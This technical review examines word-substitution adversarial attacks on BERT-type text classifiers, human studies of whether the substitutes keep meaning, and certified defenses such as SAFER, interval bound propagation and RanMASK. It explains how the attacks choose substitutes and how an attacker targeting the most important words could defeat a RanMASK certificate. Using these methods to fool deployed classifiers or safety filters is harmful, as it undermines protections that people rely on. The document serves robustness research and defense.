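*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) examined models that rank search results or score answers. Training them against gradient-guided word changes did not reliably protect them against inserted content, and stronger training sometimes went with lower robustness. This is a reason for caution about robustness to untested attacks, but it doesn't carry over directly to BERT-Attack, because inserting content is a bigger departure from word substitution than choosing a different synonym.

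## Do substitutes proposed by a language model keep the meaning?

The 2021 benchmark counted every changed answer as a mistake by the classifier. But if an attacker changes "the food was good" to "the food was bad", the classifier should switch from positive to negative. One can therefore object that a defense need not be robust to substitutions that change the meaning, and that a synonym list should leave such words out. How strong this objection is depends on how many of the attackers' substitutes keep the meaning.

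### Same label or same meaning

Let $y(x)$ be the correct label of the text $x$, and let $\tilde{x}$ be the altered text. An attack on the classifier $f$ counts as successful when $f(\tilde{x}) \neq y(x)$, but the classifier is wrong only when $f(\tilde{x}) \neq y(\tilde{x})$. These conditions are the same if both texts have the same correct label. If the substitutions change the correct label, a certificate that covered $\tilde{x}$ would guarantee a wrong answer.

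Keeping the meaning is usually a stricter requirement than keeping the label. Replacing "good" with "excellent" changes what a review says about the food, but the review is still positive. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives an exception, in which the task is to tell modern English from Early Modern English. Replacing "why" with its old synonym "wherefore" then keeps the meaning but changes the correct label.

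Attacks are prone to choosing substitutes that change the correct label, because at each step they look for the candidate that lowers that label's score the most. If the classifier is reasonably accurate, words that change the sentiment will have a large effect on this score. Hauser and colleagues found signs of this in Yelp reviews. Of the words that BERT-Attack replaced, 75% were relatively more frequent in training reviews with the correct label than in those with the opposite label, compared with only 36% of the substitutes.

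BERT-Attack's substitutes were also common words, occurring a median of 3,398 times in the training data, compared with 19 for TextFooler's. TextFooler seems to rely more on words that are rare in the training data, and BERT-Attack on common words associated with the other label.

### Do readers still give the same label?

Li, Ma and colleagues had three judges label a mix of original and BERT-Attack texts, 100 of each per task, for IMDB reviews and for MNLI, a natural language inference dataset. The majority label was correct for 91% of the original IMDB reviews and 85% of the altered ones, a difference within sampling error. For MNLI, the figures were 90% and 70%, so the attack clearly made it harder for people to give the expected label. Li, Ma and colleagues suggest that the two sentences in an MNLI pair share many words, so changing one of these words obscures how the sentences are related.

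One BERT-Attack example shows how hard it can be to decide whether a substitution is valid. The first sentence is "Some rooms have balconies", the second says that all of the rooms have them, and the expected label is "contradiction". BERT-Attack replaced "Some" with "Many", and the classifier's output changed to "neutral".

"Some" and "many" are not synonyms. If three rooms out of 200 have balconies, it is true that some rooms have balconies but false that many do. Still, the correct label arguably stays the same. In strict logic, both words are compatible with "all", so both pairs are neutral. In everyday conversation, both suggest "not all", so both pairs are contradictions. The classifier gave the two pairs different labels, which is an error on either reading, even though the substitution changes the meaning.

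A larger study, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023), compared contextual substitutes with those from fixed lists. It surveyed 378 adults about texts that nine attacks had altered to fool sentiment classifiers. Each participant labeled five altered and five original texts as positive or negative, and never saw both versions of the same text in this part of the survey. This gives about 210 answers per attack. The table shows seven of the attacks.

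| Attack | Source of substitutes | Answers matching the original label (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (original texts) | – | 88.8 |
| TextFooler | Counter-fitted vectors | 85.9 |
| Genetic attack, version by Jia and colleagues | Counter-fitted vectors | 84.2 |
| PWWS | WordNet | 74.8 |
| BERT-Attack | BERT | 71.1 |
| PSO | HowNet | 63.5 |
| BAE | BERT | 55.4 |
| CLARE | RoBERTa-type model | 55.4 |

For BAE and CLARE, participants did little better than a coin toss. CLARE also inserts and merges words, so its result doesn't reflect substitutions alone. Texts from the two attacks based on counter-fitted vectors did not differ significantly from the originals.

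Some wrong answers were just slips, since participants also mislabeled 11.2% of the originals. If they made slips at the same rate on altered texts, the share $s$ of BERT-Attack's texts that kept their label satisfies

$$0.888\,s + 0.112\,(1-s) = 0.711,$$

which gives $s \approx 0.77$. The same calculation gives 96% for TextFooler and 57% for BAE. Participants may have guessed more often when a text was garbled, in which case the true shares are higher.

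BAE did better in Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, where raters agreed with the original sentiment for 82% of BAE's successful texts, compared with 93% for TextFooler and 86% for the genetic attack. Several differences between the studies could explain BAE's better result. Mozes and colleagues used only IMDB reviews, which are long enough for the sentiment to survive a few bad substitutions, whereas Dyrmishi and colleagues also included short review sentences. Mozes and colleagues also averaged the ratings of three or four people per text and dropped texts whose average was exactly neutral. In both studies, however, BAE preserved the label less often than TextFooler.

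### Do readers accept the new word?

Hauser and colleagues had crowdworkers judge single substitutions instead of whole texts. For each of four attacks, they showed the workers 100 pairs of an original word and its replacement without context, and another 100 pairs inside 11-word fragments with the changed word highlighted. The workers rated how strongly they agreed that the change preserves the meaning, from 1 ("Strongly Disagree") to 7 ("Strongly Agree"). Ten workers rated each pair without context, and five rated each pair with context.

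| Attack | Average rating, words alone | Average rating, in context | Rated above 5 in context (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 3.88 | 3.47 | 24 |
| PWWS | 3.83 | 2.70 | 13 |
| BERT-Attack | 2.27 | 2.55 | 7 |
| BAE | 1.64 | 1.85 | 3 |

Few substitutions from any attack reached a rating of 5, which means "Somewhat Agree". Context lowered the ratings for PWWS the most, probably because many WordNet synonyms match a sense of the word that the sentence doesn't use. The ratings for BERT-Attack and BAE were slightly higher with context, as expected, since these attacks choose words to fit the sentence, but they were still the lowest.

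Most attacks change several words. Hauser and colleagues call an attack valid only if every substitution in it is valid. If $p(i)$ is the probability that a successful attack changes $i$ words and $q$ is the share of valid substitutions, the share of valid attacks is approximately

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} p(i)\, q^{\,i},$$

where $N$ is the largest number of words an attack may change. For TextFooler, $q$ is about 0.24. An attack that changes one word is therefore valid 24% of the time, one that changes two words 6% of the time, and one that changes three words 1.4% of the time. Averaged over the actual numbers of changed words, about 4% of TextFooler's successful attacks are valid. The estimate is slightly lower for PWWS, below 2% for BERT-Attack and about 1% for BAE. Between 96% and 99% of successful attacks are therefore invalid by this standard.

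The formula treats the substitutions in a text as independent. Hauser and colleagues concede that they aren't, but argue that the estimates are, if anything, too high, partly because readers are less likely to accept several changes together than each one separately. But the estimates could also be too low, because some texts probably offer good substitutes for many of their words and others for almost none. If $q$ were 0.48 in half of the texts and 0 in the rest, the average would still be 0.24, but 5.5% of three-word attacks would be valid instead of 1.4%. Contextual substitutes do badly either way, since even if every attack changed only one word, just 7% of BERT-Attack's successes and 3% of BAE's would be valid.

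### Why the question matters

Human judgments of the genetic attack by Alzantot and colleagues depend on the question asked. In the original study, volunteers usually gave the altered reviews the expected sentiment label. Morris and colleagues instead asked people to rate whether the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 ("Strongly Disagree") to 5 ("Strongly Agree"). The genetic attack averaged 2.70, below the midpoint of 3, and TextFooler averaged 3.28. Both scores are below 4 ("Agree"), the minimum that Morris and colleagues propose for a valid substitution.

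They also advise against asking how "similar" two texts are, because two long texts that differ in a few words look similar even if one of those words reverses a claim. Hauser and colleagues add that people who compare long documents may not check the details. The judges in the BERT-Attack study may not have compared the texts at all. They gave the original IMDB reviews a "semantic" score of 4.1 out of 5 and the altered ones 3.9, and a separate score for the originals makes sense only if the judges rated each text on its own.

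Workers can misread even a direct question about meaning. In a test by Hauser and colleagues, many workers agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserves the meaning, apparently because they judged whether both words fit the same context. The researchers then added an example and a note explaining the difference.

A film review from the study by Mozes and colleagues shows why people can judge that a substitution changes a word's meaning but still give the text its original label. The review begins "it boggles the mind how big name stars" could take part in "one of the dullest movies" the reviewer has ever seen. TextFooler changed "dullest" to "neatest", which reverses the word's meaning, and a rater who saw only those two words would reject the substitution. But the rest of the review made the reviewer's opinion clear, and raters gave the altered review the most negative score possible.

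A defense's measured accuracy depends heavily on the standard for judging whether substitutes keep the meaning. In the 2021 benchmark, BERT-Attack lowered SAFER's accuracy on IMDB from 91.5% to 38.5%. If 23% of the altered reviews had a new correct label, as the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues suggests for BERT-Attack, SAFER's changed answers on those were correct, and its accuracy was about 51%. If only 2% of the attacks were valid, as Hauser and colleagues estimate, its accuracy was about 90%. These figures are only illustrations, because the benchmark required a higher sentence similarity than either study and its substitutes may therefore have been better.

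For a sentiment classifier, whether the correct label stays the same matters more than whether each new word is a synonym, because the classifier's task is to get the label right. By that standard, contextual attacks still expose many real errors, although fewer than their success rates suggest. The estimate of 96% to 99% is evidence that these attacks rarely achieve their designers' aim of preserving the meaning, but it doesn't show that the classifiers' answers were correct.

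### Wrong senses and missing words

Chiang and Lee use the sentence "I highly recommend it" to explain why so many substitutes are invalid. "Recommend" here means to express a good opinion of something, and WordNet's only synonym for that sense is "commend". For another sense, to push for something, the synonyms are "urge" and "advocate". A list that ignores context contains all three words, but "I highly urge it" makes no sense as praise for a film. The list also leaves out "endorse", which would fit the review well, because WordNet lists it under neither sense.

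Chiang and Lee examined 26,600 substitutions that PWWS made in news articles. Only about 20% were synonyms for the sense of the word used in the article, while 75.4% were synonyms for a different sense. Most of the rest were other forms of the same word.

Counter-fitted vectors and BERT propose even fewer synonyms. In the counts given earlier, fewer than one in 100 candidates was a synonym in the right sense, and between 27 and 29 of every 30 were not synonyms, antonyms or other forms of the original word. Chiang and Lee consider these candidates mostly unrelated to the original word and think no attack should use them.

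The candidates for "Private" in the headline "Second Private Team Sets Launch Date for Human Spaceflight" support this view only in part. The counter-fitted neighbors include "Soldier", "Clandestine" and "Confidential", which belong to other senses of the word. BERT's candidates with the word visible include "independent", which would fit the headline quite well and isn't among the 30 counter-fitted neighbors. But they also include "public", "facebook" and "2012". BERT can therefore produce a good substitute that a fixed list lacks, but an attacker still has to separate it from the bad ones.

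Chiang and Lee treat a WordNet listing as a minimum requirement for a valid substitute, which rules out words like "endorse". They didn't ask people to rate the unlisted candidates, so the true share of acceptable substitutes is higher than the share they counted, by an unknown amount.

The attacks' automatic filters don't reliably separate good candidates from bad ones. When Chiang and Lee replaced words in news articles with antonyms, the sentence-similarity scores were almost the same as with synonyms. This explains how BAE could get the lowest ratings in Hauser and colleagues' experiments even though it required a similarity of 0.936.

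Similarity between counter-fitted vectors is much better at detecting antonyms. It scored 0.98 at telling right-sense synonyms from antonyms, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, but only 0.63 at telling right-sense synonyms from wrong-sense ones. A distance limit therefore removes "bad" from the list for "good" but may well keep "urge" for "recommend".

### The defenders' lists by the same standard

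The objection that attackers' substitutes change the meaning also applies to the defenders' lists. Formento and colleagues wrote in 2025 that counter-fitted vectors allow a word to be replaced only with a "previously vetted synonym". But Chiang and Lee found that only about one in 25 counter-fitted candidates was a synonym of the original word in any of its senses.

Those counts are for 30 neighbors, and defenders usually keep at most eight, which are closer to the original word. But their distance limits are still looser than people's judgments would support. Morris and colleagues found that raters agree, on average, that TextFooler preserves the meaning when cosine similarity is at least 0.9 between words and 0.98 between sentences. SAFER's limit for words is 0.8, and the usual Euclidean limit is equivalent to about 0.875. In the same study, raters scored the genetic attack, whose settings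 many defenders copied, lower than TextFooler. However, that attack can replace a word repeatedly, so it may stray further from the original than a fixed list allows.

With the stricter limits and a grammar checker, the average rating for TextFooler on IMDB rose from 3.41 to 4.06, while its success rate fell from 85.0% to 13.9%. On Yelp, the success rate fell from 93.2% to 5.3%. When Morris and colleagues removed only the limit on word similarity, the success rate on IMDB rose back to 87.1%. Most of the attack's earlier successes had therefore depended on substitutes that were too different from the original words.

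Hauser and colleagues object that these limits exclude many substitutions with lower similarity that raters accepted. The limits also favor other forms of the same word, as when the stricter attack changed "world oil market" to "world oil marketed". The grammar checker missed this error, as it does most errors of this kind. When Chiang and Lee put an average of 4.37 verbs per text into the wrong form, the checker reported an average of 0.97 errors.

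The lists do much better when judged by whether the text keeps its label. Jia and colleagues' version of the genetic attack, which takes every substitute from a list for the original word, had no significant effect on the labels participants gave in the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues. This supports the certificates' assumption that altered texts keep their label, at least when only some of the replaceable words have changed.

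### Ratings from 2024 to 2026

Contextual substitutes did very badly in a more recent study with human raters. *Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 6* (Przybyła, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition in which six teams attacked classifiers that detect misinformation. The organizers chose 100 successful attacks per team on a fact-checking task, where the classifier compares a claim with evidence from Wikipedia. One organizer and one participant rated each altered text as preserving the meaning, changing it or making no sense, and another organizer settled disagreements.

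In *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack*, Fazla, Krauter and colleagues (2025) used BeamAttack, which takes substitutes from RoBERTa and explores several combinations of changes at once. They report that only 7% of the rated texts preserved the original meaning, while 63% changed it and 30% made no sense. Nearly all of these texts targeted one classifier, and an automatic measure of meaning preservation gave the attacks on that classifier for the same task an average score of 0.84 out of 1.

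Fazla and colleagues blame the changed meanings on the masked language model, which can propose antonyms, and the nonsense on BeamAttack's option to delete words. Fact-checking is also a demanding test because replacing one year or place name with another changes the claim, whereas the same replacement in a film review would usually not change its sentiment.

Recent work still often relies on automatic checks. *destroR* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on Bangla classifiers, uses a similarity threshold and states that only a study with human raters could confirm that its attacks preserve meaning. In *perturber* (2026), which presents a service for altering texts without changing their meaning, a judge model rated the meaning as unchanged after 74% of word-level edits and 100% of formatting changes. These rates are much higher than the human ratings above, but the service doesn't search for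 the most damaging words, and a judge model may miss changes that people would notice.

### Can people find valid substitutes?

If almost no valid substitutions could fool a classifier, better attacks wouldn't help and the gaps in the synonym lists would matter little. Mozes and colleagues tested whether people could find such substitutions. In the main task, 43 crowdworkers replaced single words in 170 IMDB reviews and saw after each round how a RoBERTa classifier's prediction had changed. They were told to preserve the meaning and grammar.

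The workers fooled the classifier on 48.8% of the reviews. But other people judged that only 58% of these altered reviews kept their original sentiment, a lower share than for any of the four automatic attacks in the study. People trying to change a classifier's answer apparently find it hard to notice when they have also changed the sentiment. The workers therefore fooled the classifier while preserving the sentiment on about 28% of the reviews (48.8% × 58%). They averaged 11 queries per sentiment-preserving success, compared with 293 for BAE and 515 for TextFooler.

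BERT-Attack occasionally finds a substitute that almost anyone would accept as keeping the meaning. In one IMDB review, the writer asks whether a film adaptation altered facts "to make the story more 'horrible'". BERT-Attack replaced "story" with "plot", and the classifier's prediction changed from negative to positive.

Language models can produce good substitutes more consistently when the goal isn't to fool a classifier. In *Lexical Substitution is not Synonym Substitution*, Vladika, Meisenbacher and Matthes (2025) gave RoBERTa the original sentence followed by a copy with one word masked, then used WordNet to filter out unsuitable predictions such as antonyms. In a survey, 21 people chose the best of three replacements, one each from the model, an older method and human annotators. When they could see the original word and had to pick a single replacement, they chose the model's suggestion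 62% of the time and the annotators' 25% of the time. When the word was hidden, the model's and annotators' suggestions did about equally well.

The respondents were colleagues of the researchers, and they judged which word was most suitable, not whether it kept the meaning. But the study shows that people can prefer a contextual substitute to one written by a person. Vladika and colleagues also replaced every word they could in a sample of AG News articles and trained a new classifier on the result. Its accuracy was 83.0%, compared with 88.4% for the original articles, so most of the information about an article's topic remained.

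An attacker would have to find the few substitutes that both preserve the label and fool the classifier. The workers' 28% success rate suggests that such substitutes exist for a substantial minority of reviews. Mozes and colleagues didn't compare the workers' words with any defender's list, so we don't know how many of these successes a certificate would have ruled out.

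## Can the list be extended to contextual substitutes?

A defender could build the substitution lists from a language model's suggestions and certify against those. This is mathematically possible for an attack such as BERT-Attack, which computes its candidates from the original text. But the wider lists are much harder to certify against, some of the substitutions should change the label, and the candidates may change once the text is altered. A defender can also train on contextual substitutes, which has made classifiers somewhat more robust but provides no proof of robustness.

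### Which attacks a list can capture

Li, Ma and colleagues run BERT once on the unaltered text and keep its top $K$ predictions for each position. Let $C_K(x,i)$ be the predictions for position $i$. As long as BERT-Attack replaces only words that BERT doesn't split into pieces, every text it can produce belongs to

$$B_K(x) = \{\, \tilde{x}_1 \dots \tilde{x}_L \;:\; \tilde{x}_i \in \{x_i\} \cup C_K(x,i) \text{ for every } i \,\}.$$

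A list of contextual candidates for each word has the same form as the perturbation set of Jia and colleagues, whose lists already depend on the sentence because a language model filters them. Interval bound propagation (IBP) needs only the smallest and largest value of each coordinate, so a box around 49 vectors is as easy to compute as one around nine. The candidates don't depend on the classifier, so the defender can compute them once for each training text and store them. BERT-Attack's filters only remove candidates, so a certificate that ignores the filters is still valid.

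Substitutes are harder to list for words that BERT splits into pieces. With $K = 48$ candidates per piece, a three-piece word has $48^3 = 110{,}592$ possible combinations. A defender could include them all, but many aren't real words and have no word vector.

CLARE's replacements also form a finite set, because Li, Zhang and colleagues work out the possible changes at each position from the original text. CLARE accepts only words with a probability above 0.005, and since probabilities add up to 1, each position has fewer than 200 candidates. Its insertions and merges still lie outside any set built from word lists.

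BAE's substitutes are harder to cover with a fixed list because BAE queries BERT again after each replacement. By the time it masks a second word, the first position may hold any of 51 words (the original or one of 50 candidates), and each can lead to different predictions. To list every candidate for the third word, the defender would have to run BERT on $51^2 = 2{,}601$ versions of the text. For the tenth word, the number is about $2 \times 10^{15}$. Putting the whole vocabulary on every list would cover every substitute, but the defender could then certify a label only if it didn't depend on the words at all. The defender could instead try to bound BERT's predictions over all the altered contexts, but interval bounds are too loose for a network like BERT.

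Even for BERT-Attack, the certificate would cover only one language model and one value of $K$. An attacker who switches from BERT to RoBERTa, or takes 100 predictions instead of 48, can again find unlisted words.

### Wider boxes

In the "best film" example, adding "first" to the list for "best" widens the box from 0.6–0.9 to 0.1–0.9. The lowest possible score is now $0.1 + 0.0 - 0.4 = -0.3$, so the certificate correctly fails, because "first film" does change the classifier's answer. Training could restore the certificate by raising the value of "first" above 0.4.

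With many loosely related words, the boxes grow for two reasons. First, more words give more extreme values. The expected range of 48 draws from a bell curve is about 1.6 times that of eight. Second, the words are further apart. Defenders usually keep neighbors within a distance of 0.5, whereas the vectors of two unrelated words are about 1.4 apart if they have length 1 and are at right angles. If the candidates were mostly unrelated to the original word, as Chiang and Lee judged BERT's to be, each side of the box could be more than four times as long, and the uncertainty after the network's first affine layer would grow by the same factor.

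Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, measured how proofs fail when boxes are too large. They used small networks that classify a sentence from a single vector representing the whole sentence. The two tasks were recognizing medical questions and recognizing when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot. Even after adversarial training, a verifier based on approximate bounds could prove that the label stayed constant on at most 6% of the large boxes, compared with at least 88% of very small cubes. But the small cubes contained few other sentences, so those proofs had little practical value.

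These boxes enclose sentence vectors, so the percentages don't apply to word lists. Certified training can also shrink the boxes around words, as it did for lists of eight. But with 48 candidates per word, it would have to pull together many words that the classifier must distinguish.

### Candidates that should change the label

Suppose BERT also proposes "weakest" for "best", and the classifier gives "weakest" the value −0.8. To certify "best film", training would have to raise the value of "weakest" above 0.4, and the classifier would then label "weakest film" positive. More generally, if $B_K(x)$ contains a text with a different correct label, no classifier can both be robust at $x$ and classify that text correctly.

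BERT-Attack's antonym filter may not catch this, because a dictionary may not list "weakest" as an opposite of "best". In Chiang and Lee's counts, BERT proposed an average of 0.09 antonyms among 30 candidates when the original word was included in its input. At that rate, a review with 100 replaceable words would have about nine antonyms on its lists. Not all of them would reverse the sentiment, but if even one did, the certificate would require the model to give the altered review the wrong label.

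A certificate needs better candidates than an attack does, because it has to hold for every combination of words on the list, while an attack can propose many bad substitutes and still find a good one. Limiting the number of changed words, as Huang and colleagues did, would exclude texts with dozens of changes but would still allow a word to be replaced with its antonym.

The defender could also drop candidates that are far from the original word in a counter-fitted space. This filter detects antonyms well, but it would also remove most of the contextual candidates, so the list would again leave out many of the attacker's words. BAE almost stopped working when Hauser and colleagues imposed even a loose version of this limit. The filter might also reject good substitutes, such as "independent" for "private".

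Asking a language model to rephrase the whole sentence doesn't solve the problem either. Casadio and colleagues used Vicuna, a chatbot from 2023, to rephrase "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?". One result was "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which leaves out the question of whether the other party is human. Two annotators each judged 50 of Vicuna's rephrasings per task. They were confident the label stayed the same for 78% and 70% of the questions about robots, and for 88% and 74% of the medical ones. They often disagreed about which rephrasings kept the label, so even careful human filtering would leave doubtful cases.

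### The classifier sees the altered sentence

Researchers compute certificates for unaltered test texts, but a deployed classifier may receive a text $\tilde{x}$ that an attacker has changed. If the lists are symmetric and the attacker made $\tilde{x}$ from $x$ with listed substitutes, then $x$ belongs to $B(\tilde{x})$, so a certificate for $\tilde{x}$ guarantees that both texts get the same label.

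This reasoning fails if the candidates for the altered sentence don't include the original word. BERT-Attack doesn't mask the word it replaces, so replacing it changes BERT's predictions for that position. The substitutes tend to be common words, and if the original word was rare, BERT may well predict other common words for the altered sentence instead.

Masking makes the relation closer to symmetric. If only one word has changed, masking it leaves the same sentence as masking the original word, so BERT makes the same predictions for the blank. The original word is a candidate if it is among BERT's top predictions, which isn't guaranteed. If two words have changed, masking one leaves the other in the context, so the predictions can differ from those for the original sentence.

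IBP's proof for an unaltered text doesn't require synonyms to be symmetric. Randomized smoothing is harder to extend to contextual lists, because the defender must draw random copies of whatever text they receive. For SAFER, Ye and colleagues assume symmetric synonyms and sampling sets of equal size. The size condition is easy to relax, because dividing the number of shared words by the size of the larger set still gives a valid bound.

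Dependence on context is a bigger problem. In SAFER, a word that the attacker leaves alone keeps its sampling set, so its overlap is 1. If a language model generates the sets, changing one word can alter the sets at every other position. Suppose an attacker changes one word in a 200-word review and the overlap at each of the other 199 positions is 0.99. The product of the overlaps is then at most $0.99^{199} \approx 0.135$. SAFER needs a product above 0.5, so it could not certify the review even if the classifier labeled every random copy correctly.

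The defender would also have to find the worst case over whole altered sentences, since the overlap at one position would depend on the words at all the others. SAFER was designed to avoid this enormous search. Keeping the sampling sets fixed and taking only the attacker's list from BERT would also avoid the search, but any candidate from another synonym group would have an overlap of 0.

### The closest existing certificates

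A brief search for certificates from 2025 and 2026 found no word-level method that takes its perturbation set from a language model, though one may exist. Bouri and Saoud still use nearest neighbors, as do Bouri and colleagues.

Some smoothing methods do use language models, but they use them to generate the defender's random copies. A 2024 method by Ji and colleagues, for example, hides random words and has a large language model fill them in. In the CluCERT paper, Wang and colleagues object that nothing checks whether the new words fit, and that so many calls to the model are expensive. CluCERT therefore uses WordNet and word vectors.

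Casadio and colleagues come closest to certifying a set of variants generated by a language model. They generate variants of a sentence, convert them into vectors, and draw a box around the vectors, rotated to fit more tightly. They then train a small network on the worst points they can find in such boxes and try to prove that its answer is constant within each box. For medical questions, they generated the variants with Polyjuice, a rewriting program based on the language model GPT-2. Of four verifiers applied to the same network and boxes, the best proved that the answer was constant in 88% of the boxes and the weakest in 29%.

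A defender could check a handful of rephrasings more easily by running the classifier on each. The box is useful because it may also cover rephrasings that nobody generated. The defender can check whether a particular new sentence falls inside the box, but has no general way to turn points in the box back into sentences and so list what the proof covers. To show that the box contains everything BERT-Attack could produce, the defender would have to convert every combination of candidates into a vector, which is impractical for all but the shortest texts.

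### Training on contextual substitutes without a proof

Adversarial training avoids most of these difficulties because it needs only examples of successful attacks. Li, Ma and colleagues attacked training texts from MNLI, a natural language inference dataset, and trained their BERT classifier further on the results. Its accuracy under BERT-Attack rose from 7.9% to 23.1%, while clean accuracy fell only from 85.1% to 84.6%. The attack also had to change 10.5% of the words instead of 8.8%. But it still fooled the classifier on almost three quarters of the texts the classifier had labeled correctly, and the researchers report no tests with other attacks.

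Some of this gain may be undesirable. BERT-Attack's changes also made it harder for human judges to give the expected label on MNLI, so training on the changed text may teach the classifier to ignore changes that alter the correct answer.

Li, Zhang and colleagues added articles altered by CLARE to the AG News training data. For BERT, CLARE's success rate fell from 79.1% to 61.1%, and the share of words it had to change rose from 6.1% to 11.2%. Clean accuracy fell by 0.2 points. For a convolutional network, the success rate fell less, from 92.7% to 82.4%, and clean accuracy fell by half a point.

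The figures for CLARE also come only from the attack used in training. Li, Zhang and colleagues mention preliminary experiments in which other attacks had more difficulty than CLARE in fooling the trained classifier. But CLARE was already stronger than those attacks in their experiments before the training, so the comparison doesn't show that the training helped against the other attacks.

*Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* (Yoo and Qi, 2021) compares the two sources of substitutes directly. Its attack, A2T, ranks words by how strongly the loss responds to small changes in their vectors, and replaces them with neighbors in a counter-fitted vector space. A variant, A2T-MLM, uses the same search and filters but takes its candidates from BERT. The table shows how often A2T-MLM succeeded against BERT classifiers after ordinary training and after training on each kind of substitute.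 MR is a set of short film-review excerpts, and SNLI is another natural language inference dataset.

| Data | Success, ordinary training (%) | Success, counter-fitted substitutes (%) | Success, BERT's substitutes (%) | Clean accuracy, ordinary / counter-fitted / BERT's (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 76.6 | 61.7 | 48.3 | 94.0 / 94.5 / 93.1 |
| MR | 37.7 | 33.2 | 24.7 | 85.4 / 85.6 / 83.8 |
| Yelp | 47.1 | 42.5 | 27.9 | 96.3 / 96.7 / 95.9 |
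| SNLI | 77.9 | 76.7 | 37.1 | 90.3 / 90.2 / 87.9 |

Training on counter-fitted neighbors gave little protection against BERT's substitutes, except on IMDB. Even there, ordinary data augmentation, which adds altered texts without choosing them to fool the classifier, did slightly better, lowering the attack's success rate to 59.6%. Training on BERT's own substitutes helped much more, but it reduced clean accuracy on all four datasets. The same was true for RoBERTa, whose accuracy fell by 0.4 to 3.0 points. Both networks lost the most accuracy on SNLI, where a single word can change how two sentences relate.

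Yoo and Qi attribute the lower accuracy to substitutes that change the meaning of a training example while its label stays the same. This may also explain why ordinary RoBERTa classifiers seemed more vulnerable to A2T-MLM than BERT classifiers, even though RoBERTa was more accurate. If a substitution changes the correct label, a more accurate classifier is more likely to change its answer, and that change counts as a successful attack.

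Yoo and Qi also ran four published attacks: TextFooler, BAE, PWWS and PSO. Against BAE, which uses a masked language model, training on BERT's substitutes worked better than training on counter-fitted ones in seven of eight comparisons. But it could make a model more vulnerable to other attacks. On Yelp, it raised TextFooler's success rate against BERT from 55.9% to 67.7%. A defender who expects both kinds of attack may therefore need both kinds of training examples, a combination they didn't test.

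Two recent training methods use language models to rewrite whole sentences, but neither provides a certificate. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) takes models that score the safety of a chatbot's responses and trains them to score paraphrases consistently, after a second language model has removed paraphrases that change the meaning. *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik, 2026) trains a detector for harmful instructions hidden in text that an AI agent reads. Its training paraphrases take little compute to produce because a language model writes them without trying to fool the detector. Training on them often made agents considerably more secure, including against attacks that adapt to the defense, but moderately less useful.

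## Can a certificate do without a synonym list?

A defender can drop the list and limit only how many words the attacker changes. For a text $x$ of $h$ words, the perturbation set then contains every text that differs from $x$ in at most $d$ positions:

$$B_d(x) = \{\, \tilde{x}_1 \dots \tilde{x}_h \;:\; \tilde{x}_i \neq x_i \text{ for at most } d \text{ positions } i \,\}.$$

Without a synonym list, the new words can be anything, so the certificate doesn't depend on which language model proposed them or how many candidates it returned. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, a 40-word text has about $10^{29}$ variants with up to five changed words. A proof can't rely on the new words being similar to the old ones, so the defenses in this section remove words at random and take a vote over the resulting predictions.

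### Hiding words at random

SAFER draws random replacements from groups of synonyms. A defender could instead draw them from the whole vocabulary, which would include every possible substitute. But *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that random words usually destroy a sentence's meaning. Delattre and colleagues measured how random replacement affected their safety filter for texts with images. The filter's accuracy was 100% on intact prompts, 75.7% when about a tenth of the text was affected, and 3.8% when half was.

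Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, hide words instead of replacing them, because a mask removes information without adding anything misleading. Their method, RanMASK, makes many copies of a text and, in each copy, masks all but $k$ randomly chosen words. A network labels each copy, and the most common label becomes the prediction. The network is usually RoBERTa, which learned to handle masks during pretraining, and Zeng and colleagues train it further on masked texts.

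Let $p_c(x)$ be the share of copies of $x$ that get the label $c$. If the attacker turns $x$ into $x'$ by changing at most $d$ words, then

$$p_c(x) - p_c(x') \le \beta\Delta, \qquad \Delta = 1 - \binom{h-d}{k} \Big/ \binom{h}{k}.$$

As in CluCERT, $\Delta$ is the probability that a copy shows at least one of $d$ changed positions. $\beta$ is the share labeled $c$ among copies of the original text that show at least one position the attacker will change.

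The proof splits the copies into two groups. A copy that hides all the changed words is the same for both texts, so its vote can't change. The other copies make up at most a share $\Delta$ of the total, and a fraction $\beta$ of them voted for $c$. In the worst case, the attack turns all of these votes against $c$, which costs it $\beta\Delta$. The label is safe if

$$p_c(x) - \beta\Delta > 0.5.$$

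Suppose a text has 40 words, each copy shows four of them, and the attacker may change five. The probability that a copy hides all five changed words is $\frac{35}{40}\cdot\frac{34}{39}\cdot\frac{33}{38}\cdot\frac{32}{37} = 0.573$, so $\Delta = 0.427$. If 90% of the copies get the correct label and $\beta$ is also 0.9, the left side is $0.9 - 0.384 = 0.516$, and the text passes. If $\beta$ is 1, the left side is 0.473, so the text fails and can be certified for only four changed words.

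With the true $\beta$ for $d$ changed positions, the left side is the share of copies that hide all the changed words and still vote for $c$. A certificate requires these copies to be a majority of all copies. "Best film" can therefore never get a certificate, because each copy shows one of its two words, so only half the copies hide the changed word.

### The problem with β

The theorem depends on the value of $\beta$ for the words that the attacker changes, and the defender doesn't know which words those will be. Zeng and colleagues estimate $\beta$ by averaging its value over 200 randomly chosen sets of positions. The average is almost identical to the overall vote share $p_c(x)$, so they use the vote share as $\beta$ in all their experiments.

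But attackers don't choose positions at random. BERT-Attack starts with the words that matter most to the classifier, and copies that show these words are especially likely to get the correct label. For these words, $\beta$ can be much closer to 1 than the average.

This can make a certificate wrong. Suppose the 40-word text is a news article about football in which five words make the topic obvious. The network labels every copy that shows at least one of them "sports", along with 82.5% of the other copies. The vote share is then $0.427 + 0.573 \times 0.825 = 0.9$, and RanMASK certifies the article against any five changed words. Suppose an attacker then replaces those five words, and the network labels every copy that shows a new word "business". "Sports" keeps only 47.3% of the vote, so the article's label changes despite the certificate.

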